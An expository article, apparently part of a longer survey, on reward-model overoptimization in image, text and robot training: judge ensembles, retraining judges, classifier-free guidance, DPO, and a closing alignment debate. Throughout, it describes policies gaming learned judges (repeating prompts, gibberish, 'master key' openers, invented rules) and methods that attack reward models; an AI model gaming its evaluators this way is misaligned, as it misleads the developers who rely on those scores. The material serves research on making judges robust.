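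These reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points, but they disagreed much more on optimized outputs. When two models with different pretraining chose the best of 16 answers in the summarization and chat tasks, they picked different answers more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining were more likely to overrate the same answers, so ensembles with varied pretraining did better than ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning. Both did better than a single reward model.

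But some exploits worked on every member of the ensemble. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. Chat assistants overused stock formats. Changing the random seed does little to remove a shortcut that every model learns from the training data.

A simple formula shows how shared errors limit an ensemble. If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation c, the mean of k judges has an error variance of

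σ² · (c + (1 − c)/k)

With c = 0.5, averaging five judges reduces the variance by 40%, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than 50%. Optimization makes averaging even less effective, because it favors outputs that all the judges overrate.

This also affects ensembles that save memory by sharing most of their weights. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three output layers and found that this reduced overoptimization compared with an ordinary reward model. But *UMM-RM* (2025), reviewing earlier work, reports that ensembles resisted reward hacking better when members had their own small add-on matrices than when they had only separate output layers. This is probably because members that share less of the network make fewer of the same mistakes.

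Judges built for different purposes should be more independent still, but they may all miss the same flaw. Hong and colleagues combined HPS with an object detector, but this only partly helped because neither judge could reliably detect distorted objects. They then added their own distortion detector, ArtifactReward, which is a vision-language model with an instruction tuned on about 200 images. GPT-4o rated the results for the smaller Janus-Pro generator.

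| Reward | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| Object detector | 0.410 | 0.440 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.481 | 0.596 |
| T2I-R1, an existing combination of several judges | 0.495 | 0.568 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| HPS, object detector and ArtifactReward | 0.577 | 0.521 |

Adding ArtifactReward, a judge that could detect distortions, improved realism far more than adding the object detector did. With ArtifactReward in place, the object detector made almost no difference to realism. Aesthetics declined somewhat as realism improved, partly because the colors were less exaggerated.

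## Retraining the judge on its own errors

An ensemble cannot reject an exploit that all its members score highly, and a KL penalty does little against flaws that the starting policy already produces often. Retraining tries to correct the scoring errors that both methods leave in place. A developer can train a judge on the kinds of input it will receive during optimization, on inputs designed to cause errors, or on failures that people have already noticed. Researchers have tried all three with images and text. Retrained judges often withstand more optimization, but retraining can introduce new weaknesses.

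### A CLIP that expects noise

CLIP guidance scores images that are still partly noise, so Nichol and colleagues trained new CLIP models for GLIDE on noised images. The image encoder took the noised image xₜ and the step number t, computing f(xₜ, t) instead of f(x). The noise followed the diffusion model's schedule, and the training task was still to match images to captions.

They compared this approach with a popular program that steered a diffusion model with the public CLIP. Such programs typically need altered copies of the image and extra loss terms to produce recognizable pictures. The noise-aware CLIP needed neither, and the team judged by eye that its pictures were equal or better. However, the two systems used different diffusion models, so retraining the judge may not fully explain the result.

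Training on noise also corrects only one mismatch between CLIP's training images and the images it scores during guidance. The new CLIP was trained on ordinary pictures with random noise added, but none of them had been altered to raise its score, as images are during guidance. This may be why human raters still preferred classifier-free guidance to guidance by the noise-aware model.

### Refreshing a reward model

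The mismatch in language training grows over time. The reward model is trained on comparisons between the starting policy's answers, but the answers it scores become less like those as the policy changes.

One remedy reuses the old comparisons but changes their weights. For any loss ℓ, starting policy π₀ and current policy π,

average of ℓ(y) under π = average of [π(y) / π₀(y)] · ℓ(y) under π₀

An answer that the current policy writes ten times as often as the starting policy therefore counts ten times as much. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model with these weights after every few policy updates, and reports significant improvements over baselines in summarization and chat. But reweighting can't add answers that the data lack. At a KL divergence of 10, the current policy's typical answer is about e¹⁰, or 22,000,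 times as likely as it was at the start, so the old data probably contain few answers like it.

The alternative is to collect new comparisons. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this process. In each round:

1. The latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions.
2. A gold model with 7 billion parameters picked the better answer in each pair.
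3. A new proxy, usually with 70 million parameters, trained on those choices, with or without the data from earlier rounds.
4. A policy with 410 million parameters trained against the proxy for 6,000 steps.

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences, as long as each round restarted from the original policy. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200.

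Pooling also gave the final proxy four times as much data, which would help even if the answers were no more relevant. The version trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons is a better test of freshness, because its proxy had no more data than the first round's. It also avoided the collapse, which is good evidence that the choice of answers to compare matters, as well as the number of comparisons.

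Retraining the judge did not fix a policy that had already gone wrong. When Wolf and colleagues continued training from the previous round's policy instead of starting again, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. The policy's outputs had become less varied, which leaves reinforcement learning fewer alternatives to strengthen. Starting from a blend of the old and new policies helped on average but did not fix the worst runs.

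Even with restarts, the gains shrank after three rounds and some overoptimization remained after four. Ideally the process would reach a stable point, where optimizing a policy against the reward model and retraining on the policy's answers leaves the reward model unchanged. Wolf and colleagues note that a known proof of convergence to such a point assumes that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs, which training with PPO doesn't guarantee.

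Human comparisons cost money, unlike the gold model's choices in this experiment. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) proposes updating the reward model at every step from the policy's own answers, with a self-supervised objective. This addresses the cost, but a judge trained on its own scores may get no signal when it overrates an answer.

A frozen judge can also remain reliable as the policy changes, at least for a while. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tests a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Over 25,600 answers from a policy in training, its calibration error, the typical gap between the estimated probability and the actual share of correct answers, was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. However, the test may have been too short for an exploit to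 spread. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, 25,600 answers would fill only 100 steps, and an exploit with an exposure of 2 would take about 138 steps to spread.

### Adversarial training and readable gradients

Fresh data shows the judge where the policy has been. Adversarial training instead searches for inputs that the judge gets wrong and trains on those. For an image classifier f with weights θ, the aim is to find

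min over θ of the average of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y)]

The inner step finds the small change δ to the image that makes the classifier's answer worst, and the outer step adjusts the weights so that the classifier labels the altered image correctly. Like the smoothing method for diffusion models, this penalizes steep slopes, but it does so by changing the judge.

Steepness matters because guidance follows the classifier's gradients. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, point out that these gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting the classifier's loss or accuracy, so ordinary training doesn't ensure that they are useful. They trained a classifier on images with both random noise and adversarial changes, stopping each attack as soon as it fooled the classifier so that heavily noised images would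 not overwhelm it early in training. Displayed as images, its gradients showed the features of the requested class more clearly and with less noise than an ordinary classifier's gradients did.

They then used each classifier to guide the same diffusion model, each at its best strength. People compared 200 pairs of pictures and gave 5,018 answers. They modestly preferred the robust classifier's pictures, choosing them in 40.4% of answers and the ordinary classifier's in 32.4%, with no preference in the rest. A standard measure of variety fell slightly, from 0.59 to 0.56. The pictures were small, and each request was a single class name instead of a caption.

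In *CLIPAG*, Ganz and Elad (2023) applied adversarial training to CLIP. They kept the text encoder frozen and trained the image encoder to match captions to altered images, limiting the changes to an average of about 1/255 per pixel value. To test the new scorer, they used it in CLIPDraw, which builds drawings from curves, and then used two other CLIP models to identify each drawing's prompt from a set of 100.

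| Scorer guiding the drawing | Altered copies used? | First model picked the right prompt | Second model picked the right prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 2% | 1% |
| CLIPAG | No | 19% | 32% |
| CLIP | Yes | 31% | 70% |
| CLIPAG | Yes | 52% | 72% |

Without altered copies, drawings made with ordinary CLIP did no better than chance. Adversarial training helped a great deal, but averaging over altered copies helped more and leaves the judge frozen. Using both was best, although adversarial training added almost nothing to averaging as measured by the second model.

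CLIPAG could also produce recognizable pictures by gradient ascent on pixels, using altered copies of the image but no generator. A separate CLIP model gave these pictures an average match score of 36.8, compared with 33.4 for VQGAN-CLIP. They were much less realistic than DALL-E's, with a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 42.3 compared with 27.5. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Ganz and Elad suggest that CLIPAG's preference for colorful, artistic images may explain the gap. Training on small adversarial changes does not penalize a broad preference of that kind.

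Ganz and Elad's next method, CLIP-JEM, trains CLIP on the results of much longer searches. In *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024), they start from random pixels and follow CLIP's gradient to raise the image's score for a caption. They add the resulting image to the training batch as a wrong match for that caption, and CLIP learns to score the real photograph above it. They then repeat the search with the updated weights, so the training images reflect the judge's current errors. CLIP-JEM also includes the adversarial training from CLIPAG.

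| Judge used for pixel ascent | Altered copies used? | FID |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPAG | No | 82.0 |
| CLIPAG | Yes | 47.6 |
| CLIP-JEM | No | 26.7 |

All three rows use the same network architecture. They are strong evidence that pixel ascent does not end in noise with every judge, since CLIP-JEM's pictures came from 50 steps of ascent on random pixels, without a generator or altered copies.

CLIP-JEM was also harder to fool with small changes. Ordinary CLIP gave pictures from an image editor an average score of 0.303 for matching their captions, and gave pure noise 0.203. An attack that changed each pixel value by at most 2/255 reversed the order, with the pictures scoring 0.205 and the noise 0.304. Under the same kind of attack, CLIP-JEM still scored the pictures higher, at 0.195 versus 0.096 for the noise. But it had been trained on both small attacks and searches from random pixels, so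 neither test was entirely new. A longer search or a different optimizer might still find textures that score too high.

*SHIFT* (2026) takes a related approach to video, updating the reward model adversarially while it fine-tunes the generator.

### Training a policy to attack the reward model

Text has no small changes of pixel value, so the search for bad inputs has to work differently. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a language model to do the searching. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models, the target R₁ and a second model R₂. The attacker's reward for an answer is

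R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ is above a threshold, and otherwise R₁ minus a penalty

The threshold for each prompt is the average score of the starting policy's answers, and λ is between 8 and 12. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 1 with the target and −2 with the second model gets a reward of 21, while an answer that scores 1 with both gets −9. The attacker is therefore pushed toward answers that the target scores above that average and the second model scores very low.

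This approach treats disagreement between reward models as a sign of poor quality, which holds only for unusual answers. In a test with a gold model, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among the starting policy's answers (−0.05) but a strong negative one among the attacker's (−0.70). Some ensembles penalize disagreement throughout training, which may therefore add noise to the reward for ordinary answers.

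Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models. They counted an attack as successful when the target model ranked the attacker's answer above an ordinary one but the evaluator ranked it below.

| Reward model | Example of what it overrated | Success according to people | Success according to Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% |
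| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Text without punctuation | 79% | 82% |

The gibberish is a closer textual counterpart to adversarial textures than the output of ordinary training runs. Llama 405B may also have misjudged it, which would explain why that model counted so few successes against the second target. The attacks on one reward model seldom worked on another.

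To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues pair each successful attack with an above-average answer from the starting policy and label the attack as the worse of the two. This needs no human labels. They add about 1,000 pairs to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer works.

They then used the repaired reward models for ordinary training. On real preference data, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model, as judged by other models. In a separate test with a gold model, the best score rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that the score began to fall later. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons was almost unchanged, at 84.0% instead of 83.3%. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional training.

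The method appears to have limits. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the trained policies worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to one another. If both reward models overrate an answer, training gives the attacker no incentive to produce it, so the method misses the same shared errors that ensembles miss. The attacker is also much better than an ordinary policy at finding bad answers. In the gold-model test, a policy trained for three times the best number of steps produced successful attacks on about 8% of prompts, while Adv-RM succeeded on nearly all. Much of the retraining may therefore fix flaws that an ordinary policy would rarely find.

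### Adding known failures

When people already know what a bad output looks like, they can add examples of it to the judge's training data without running a search. After their training run collapsed into "Thought process:", Zhao and colleagues built a judge to resist such openers. They started with 160,000 existing answers, each paired with a reference solution and a verdict. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution, kept only its first sentence, and labeled it NO. These sentences typically only stated what the problem asked for. None matched the ten master keys reserved for testing.

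Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on all 180,000 examples and called the result Master-RM. Comparing it with an earlier judge, built from the same model with only the original 160,000 examples, shows what the new ones added.

| Training data | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate | Agreement with people (kappa) | Accuracy on a hard test of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 | 80.2% |
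| 160,000 examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 | 82.5% |
| 160,000 examples and 20,000 first sentences | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 | 84.4% |

Most of the fall in the average came from the original data, while the added first sentences mainly removed the remaining weaknesses. The improvement also extended to punctuation and to words in other languages, although the added examples were sentences. A larger version with 32 billion parameters did slightly worse on the master keys, averaging 0.8%.

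The verdicts in the original data came from Qwen2.5-72B, which itself accepts master keys 66.8% of the time. The model trained on these verdicts probably avoided this weakness because most of the 160,000 answers were real attempts at a solution, and Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts on such answers are good.

These rates measure only how Master-RM handles ten fixed strings, not what would happen if a policy trained against it could look for others. Zhao and colleagues suggest studying phrases from the end of a solution, such as claims that the work has been checked. A judge that has learned to reject openings might still accept a confident ending.

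ArtifactReward, the distortion detector that Hong and colleagues built, also learned from known failures, but from only about 200 images and with no change to the model's weights. An automatic method used the images, some distorted and some clean, to improve the instruction given to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The instruction asks whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts, and the score is

p(no) / [p(yes) + p(no)]

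where p is the probability the model gives to each reply. On the team's 202 pairs of clean and distorted images, it scored 80%, while eight existing judges scored between 39% and 68%. The comparison does not include the same model with an untuned instruction, so it is unclear how much the 200 images contributed.

Unlike Master-RM, ArtifactReward has been used as a training reward. It brought gains alongside HPS and the object detector, and also when added to ORM, which checks whether an image matches its prompt. Adding it to ORM raised GPT-4o's realism rating from 0.475 to 0.560 and its prompt-consistency rating from 0.321 to 0.334. But GPT-4o is also a learned judge, and people did not check whether the generator had found distortions that both judges miss, which is possible given an error rate of one pair in five.

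### Why a retrained judge can still fail

Retraining can make a judge both more accurate and easier to exploit. This happened to the math verifier that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned, and Lyu and colleagues later confirmed that policies exploited it more often than the original. Huang and colleagues added roughly 20,000 correct judgments to the training data, whereas Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 worthless answers. The content of the new data may therefore matter more than the amount, although the two judges also differed in size and in whether they reasoned before giving a verdict.

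*Diffusion-DRF*, a method for training video generators, uses a frozen general-purpose model instead of a specially tuned judge. It argues that such a model is harder to exploit than one tuned to produce a single number. This is plausible because training on a narrow task does nothing to preserve abilities that the task doesn't use. But the results on master keys suggest the opposite. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B accepted most of the worthless answers, while the small judge fine-tuned on Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts rejected nearly all of them.

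The history of image classifiers gives a stronger reason for caution. Kawar and colleagues describe a continuing cycle in which better attacks lead to better defenses, which lead to better attacks. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed how to bypass ten methods of detecting adversarial examples.

Readable gradients are weak evidence that a judge is hard to fool. In 2024, Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defense called *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, which combines predictions from several layers of a classifier on noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. Attacks on it produced changes that looked like the target class, much as they do with an adversarially trained classifier. But Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Carlini and Florian Tramèr then found that the defense's randomness and averaging had hidden useful gradients from standard attacks. Their attacks, adapted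 to the defense, reduced its accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images from 62% to 11%.

A language policy in training is usually a less capable attacker than these researchers, since it can build only on exploits it happens to sample. A repair that would not stop a determined attacker might therefore still last a whole training run. But policies can get past repairs too. In the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues, the policy's invented rules still worked on the gold judge after the team rewrote the judge's instructions.

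## Steering without a separate judge

Retraining a judge can introduce new errors for an optimizer to find. Another approach uses no separate judge and steers a generator with what it has itself learned. In image generation, a method of this kind, classifier-free guidance, largely displaced CLIP guidance. Jin, Shi and Gu (2025) describe it in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* as the standard method, used in nearly all large diffusion systems. The closest counterpart for language models is direct preference optimization, which learns from human preferences without a separate reward model.

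### The doubt about classifier guidance

Classifier guidance, the older technique that CLIP guidance is based on, uses an image classifier's gradient to steer generation. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) pointed out that this resembles an adversarial attack, since both follow a classifier's gradient to raise its confidence in a chosen label.

The resemblance cast doubt on the technique's results. Two standard measures of generated images, FID and Inception Score, rely on an image classifier. Inception Score, for example, is high when the classifier confidently assigns each picture to one class and the pictures cover many classes. Following one classifier's gradient might have improved these scores by fooling another classifier, without making better pictures. Ho and Salimans wanted to know whether guidance could work without a classifier.

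### The classifier inside a generator

A generator trained on captioned images already contains a classifier of a kind. Let p(x) be the probability density of image x among all images, and p(x | y) its density among images with caption y. Bayes' rule gives

p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y) / p(x)

An image therefore fits a caption well if it is much more likely with the caption than without it. The ratio p(x | y)/p(x) is called the implicit classifier. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to the image removes p(y), which doesn't depend on x:

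∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ log p(x | y) − ∇ log p(x)

A diffusion model can estimate both terms on the right. It learns to predict the noise ε in an image, and this prediction approximates −σ∇ log p(x), where σ is the noise level. Using the difference in place of a classifier's gradient gives the sampling formula

ε̂(x | y) = ε(x | ∅) + s · [ε(x | y) − ε(x | ∅)]

where ∅ is an empty caption and s is the guidance scale. At s = 0 the generator ignores the caption, and at s = 1 it follows the caption in the ordinary way. Larger values exaggerate the difference the caption makes.

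One network can make both predictions if some of its training examples have no caption. Ho and Salimans, who used class labels instead of captions, found that removing the labels from 10% or 20% of examples worked about equally well, and removing 50% worked worse. Nichol and colleagues taught GLIDE to predict without a caption after its main training, by fine-tuning it with 20% of the captions left blank. Most of the extra computation comes when generating images, because the network has to run twice at every denoising step.

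In the ideal case, the guided images would follow a distribution proportional to

p(x) · p(y | x)^s

This is the tilted optimum under a KL penalty, with p(x) as the starting policy, log p(y | x) as the reward and β = 1/s, so raising the guidance scale is like weakening the penalty.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose x is the brightness of an image, measured so that all images together have mean 0 and variance 2. Images captioned "a sunny beach" have mean 1 and variance 1, and both distributions are normal. The gradients of the log densities are −x/2 for all images and 1 − x for beaches, so the guided gradient is

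−x/2 + s · [(1 − x) + x/2] = s − (s + 1)x/2

This is the gradient for a normal distribution with mean 2s/(s + 1) and variance 2/(s + 1). At s = 3, the mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.5, so the guided beaches are brighter on average than real ones and vary less.

Real samplers do not draw from exactly this distribution. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) solves a version of the example in which both means are zero, and compares DDPM, a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, with DDIM, which does not.

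| Guidance scale | Ideal variance | Variance with DDPM | Variance with DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.002 |

Both samplers lose more variety than the ideal formula predicts. The formula sharpens the distribution of clean images and then adds noise, whereas guidance sharpens the noisy distribution separately at each step, which gives a different result.

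### Why guidance is less exposed to a judge's errors

Ho and Salimans tested their method on 128 × 128 images from ImageNet. The table converts their guidance weights to the scale s.

| Guidance scale | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2.0 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 5.0 | 21.53 | 421 |

Light guidance improved both Inception Score and FID, so gains like those from classifier guidance don't require a classifier's gradient. This makes the earlier gains less suspicious, though it doesn't prove they were genuine. With stronger guidance, Inception Score kept rising while FID became much worse. This looks like overoptimization, although no judge was steering the images. FID also penalizes lost variety, so the individual images may not have become worse.

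Classifier-free guidance is probably protected mainly by what its networks learn to predict. Ordinary training does little to constrain a classifier's gradient, whereas a diffusion model's loss directly measures errors in the noise predictions that classifier-free guidance uses. The diffusion model is also trained on noisy images and has to account for the whole image, while CLIP can ignore anything that doesn't help match captions. This explanation is an inference, but it fits GLIDE's human evaluation, in which people preferred classifier-free guidance to guidance by a CLIP model trained on noisy images.

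The implicit classifier can be wrong. Ho and Salimans note that classifiers derived from generators by Bayes' rule are often worse than ordinary ones, and come with no guarantee when the generator is imperfect. They also point out that the difference between two estimated gradients may not be the gradient of any classifier. The sampler may therefore have no proxy score to optimize.

### What strong guidance costs

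Jin and colleagues explain the loss of variety by dividing sampling into three stages. Suppose that most images captioned "a dog" show Labradors and a few show poodles. While the image is still mostly noise, guidance pulls it toward an exaggerated average of all the dogs, which is closer to a Labrador than to a poodle. In the middle stage, each image develops into one breed or the other. Guidance doesn't change which positions at the start of this stage lead to poodles, but the first stage has left few images near those positions. In the last stage, guidance makes the fine details of images of the same breed more alike.

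The proofs assume that the images for a caption form simple, normally distributed clusters, but experiments on real diffusion models agreed with the main predictions. Strong guidance early in sampling reduced overall variety, and strong guidance late made fine details more uniform. Varying the strength during sampling improved both quality and variety.

High guidance scales also produce unnaturally saturated colors, which Ho and Salimans noticed in their own samples. Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, traced this to part of the guidance step. Let D be the model's estimate of the finished image given the caption, and Δ the difference between this and its estimate without the caption. Guidance produces

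D + (s − 1)Δ

Δ has one component parallel to D and one perpendicular to it. The parallel component usually just multiplies D by a number greater than 1, which pushes pixel values toward their extremes. If the parallel component is 2% as long as D, a scale of 15 multiplies D by 1 + 14 × 0.02 = 1.28. The perpendicular component brings most of the improvement in quality.

Sadat and colleagues therefore shrank the parallel component. They also limited the size of each step and reduced its overlap with earlier steps. The table compares standard guidance with their version. Recall measures how much of the variety in real images the generated ones cover.

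| Generator and guidance scale | Saturation | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S, 4 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.48 → 0.62 | 10.42 → 6.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, 10 | 0.36 → 0.27 | 0.41 → 0.49 | 27.53 → 22.21 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, 15 | 0.28 → 0.18 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 26.29 → 25.35 |

The colors improved throughout, but Stable Diffusion XL gained almost no variety. Strong guidance can also still oversaturate images with this kind of correction. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) applies a similar correction to a related method that steers away from a weaker model's predictions. Images became oversaturated above a scale of about 2 without the correction, and above 2.5 to 3 with it.

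Vivid colors alone are therefore not enough to show that a generator has exploited a judge, as happened with Human Preference Score v2.

### Direct preference optimization

Guidance can steer a language model by exaggerating the difference a prompt makes to the probability of each next token. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) reports gains in question answering, reasoning, code and translation. People preferred a guided chat assistant to the unguided version 75% of the time. Guidance makes a model follow its prompt more closely, but it doesn't teach the model which answers people prefer.

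Direct preference optimization (DPO) does teach this. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the formula for the tilted optimum and solve it for the reward, which gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Here x is a prompt and y an answer. Z(x), which makes the probabilities add up to 1, is very hard to compute, because it sums over every possible answer. But it is the same for all answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so it cancels. What remains is the implicit reward,

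r̂(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

A developer can put this expression into the usual loss for reward models and train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This training needs neither a separate reward model nor new samples from the policy. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO on summarization and dialogue.

The implicit reward resembles the implicit classifier, since both compare how likely an output is under two versions of a generator. However, the implicit reward has to fit people's preferences, which can require very large changes to the generator's probabilities. Suppose β = 0.1, and training doubles the probability of a preferred answer and halves that of a rejected one. The preferred answer's implicit reward is then higher by 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, which corresponds to winning only 53% of comparisons.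 To reach 73%, training must change the odds between the two answers by a factor of about 22,000.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO has no separate judge to exploit, but too much training still makes its policies worse. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β. Their gold score was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to one from the dataset.

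With all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When β allowed a large divergence, policies often peaked after a quarter of the training data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest was more resistant, especially with IPO.

The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning, d(a − b·log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, also fit these results. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but about the same as that of a quadratic in d. The data therefore support a rise and fall more strongly than they support this exact curve.

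Although DPO tends to exaggerate a preference for length, adding a length penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter model did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. The usual training statistics were of little use for detecting the decline. The accuracy with which a policy's implicit reward ranked pairs of answers was almost unrelated to the quality of its summaries.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest that the loss constrains the policy too little. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, all equally likely under the starting policy. One annotator prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared C with either. The loss is then lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. A policy can meet this condition by giving A and B 50% each, or by giving them 0.5% each and C the other 99%.

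In a small artificial task with one preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data. With an ordinary reward model, the policy would have to sample such a sequence before training could exploit an error in its score. In DPO, this extrapolation changes the policy directly, so exposure can't predict these failures.

### Learning from labeled examples

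Another way to avoid optimizing against a judge is to have it label existing data, then train a generator to tell good examples from bad ones. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) did this with small language models. For one task, a toxicity classifier scored each sentence in the training text, and a marker before the sentence recorded whether it was good or bad. The model learned from both kinds, and after training, the team prompted it with the "good" marker.

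The average toxicity score of the model's text was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training. The same classifier supplied the labels and the final scores, so the result doesn't rule out consistent classifier errors. But the training never rewarded the model for finding new text that the classifier scored well. The classifier only had to score existing text, which is much easier than accurately scoring text optimized against it.

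Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, combined labels with guidance to control simulated robots. A value model labels each recorded action according to whether it was at least as good as the policy's average. A diffusion policy learns to produce actions with and without the label, and guidance then exaggerates the difference. The target distribution is

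π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · p(good | a)^s

If the labels reflect the true value of each action and sampling is exact, the guided policy is provably at least as good as the original. One reason to use this method is that following a value model's gradient can lead to adversarial actions, especially ones unlike those in the data.

One comparison tested several methods with the same value model. On a manipulation task called "square", guidance succeeded 50.0% of the time, while a method that follows the value model's gradient succeeded 4.4% of the time. In a large maze, the gradient method succeeded 98.3% of the time and guidance 75.0%, so avoiding the gradient is not always an advantage.

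### The limit set by the data

Frans and colleagues also tried guidance without a value model, using the robot's goal as the label. With a guidance scale of 3, success on one block-moving task rose to 37%, from 13% with ordinary imitation. Success on the hardest puzzle stayed at 0%. Guidance can make good behavior more common, but the policy needs examples to learn that behavior from.

For both images and text, steering without a separate judge helps least when the aim is to do better than any available example. Classifier-free guidance can make an image of a beach more typical of its caption, or even brighter than real beaches, but it can't check whether the result is better. DPO learns only from the answers that people compared, and conditioning on a "good" marker mostly produces text like the best in the training data.

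Going further requires a way to evaluate new attempts. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained real robots with a method similar to that of Frans and colleagues, but repeatedly collected new attempts, recorded whether they succeeded and retrained the value model. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the robots' output per hour and roughly halved their failures. *CFG-Policy* (2026) likewise combines guidance with reinforcement learning on new experience.

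Image generation has returned to learned judges for a similar reason. A caption describes what a picture should contain, but gives little indication of which of two matching pictures people would prefer. Developers therefore fine-tune generators on rewards such as PickScore and Human Preference Score v2, and have begun building judges for newer kinds of output. *WorldReward* (2026), for example, trains a multimodal language model to compare videos from generators that respond to camera movements. The model explains its reasoning about camera control and visual quality, then picks a winner for each.

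## What the image results are taken to imply for AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Since 2022, researchers on both sides of a dispute about how hard this is have cited image generators as evidence. One side cites how well these models have learned what faces look like, while the other cites the results of searching for the image that a model scores highest.

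### Faces and the fragility of value

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, listed gaps in the usual argument that superhuman AI would threaten human existence. She questioned Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile, so omitting a single component from an AI's goal could ruin the result. For example, an AI that shared every human value except the dislike of boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever.

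Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. Yet models trained on photographs don't forget noses. She shows eight unselected portraits from a website of generated faces and says that almost none on the site are blatantly malformed, though she once saw one made of neon green goo. A child drawing from memory might skip the nose, and a person writing down human values from memory might skip boredom. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

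1. A model trained on many examples can learn a complicated concept, such as a face, with only small errors.
2. Human values are complicated too, and a model could learn them from examples.
3. The errors in the learned values would then probably be small.
4. Small errors are tolerable, because people's values already differ from one another's.

Grace uses d for the distance between the learned values and human values, and argues that safety requires d to be small, not zero. She says d could be large if there are too few examples, or if the system only pretends to share human values until people release it.

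Some readers objected that a capable AI might know exactly what people value but have no inclination to act on it. The face analogy can't settle this, because a portrait generator uses what it has learned about faces only to draw them.

### The most facelike image

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that he would be impressed when the "maximally-facelike image" looked human. His reply was a single line, but the reasoning behind it seems to be this:

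1. A powerful AI would search for the outcomes that its learned values score highest, instead of settling for typical ones.
2. The input that a learned model scores highest can look nothing like the examples it learned from.
3. Good performance on ordinary examples therefore says little about the outcome the AI would choose.

Grace and Soares can agree that models learn the distribution of faces. They disagree about whether this is enough, since the learned concept may also have to remain accurate when an optimizer searches for the image that scores highest on it.

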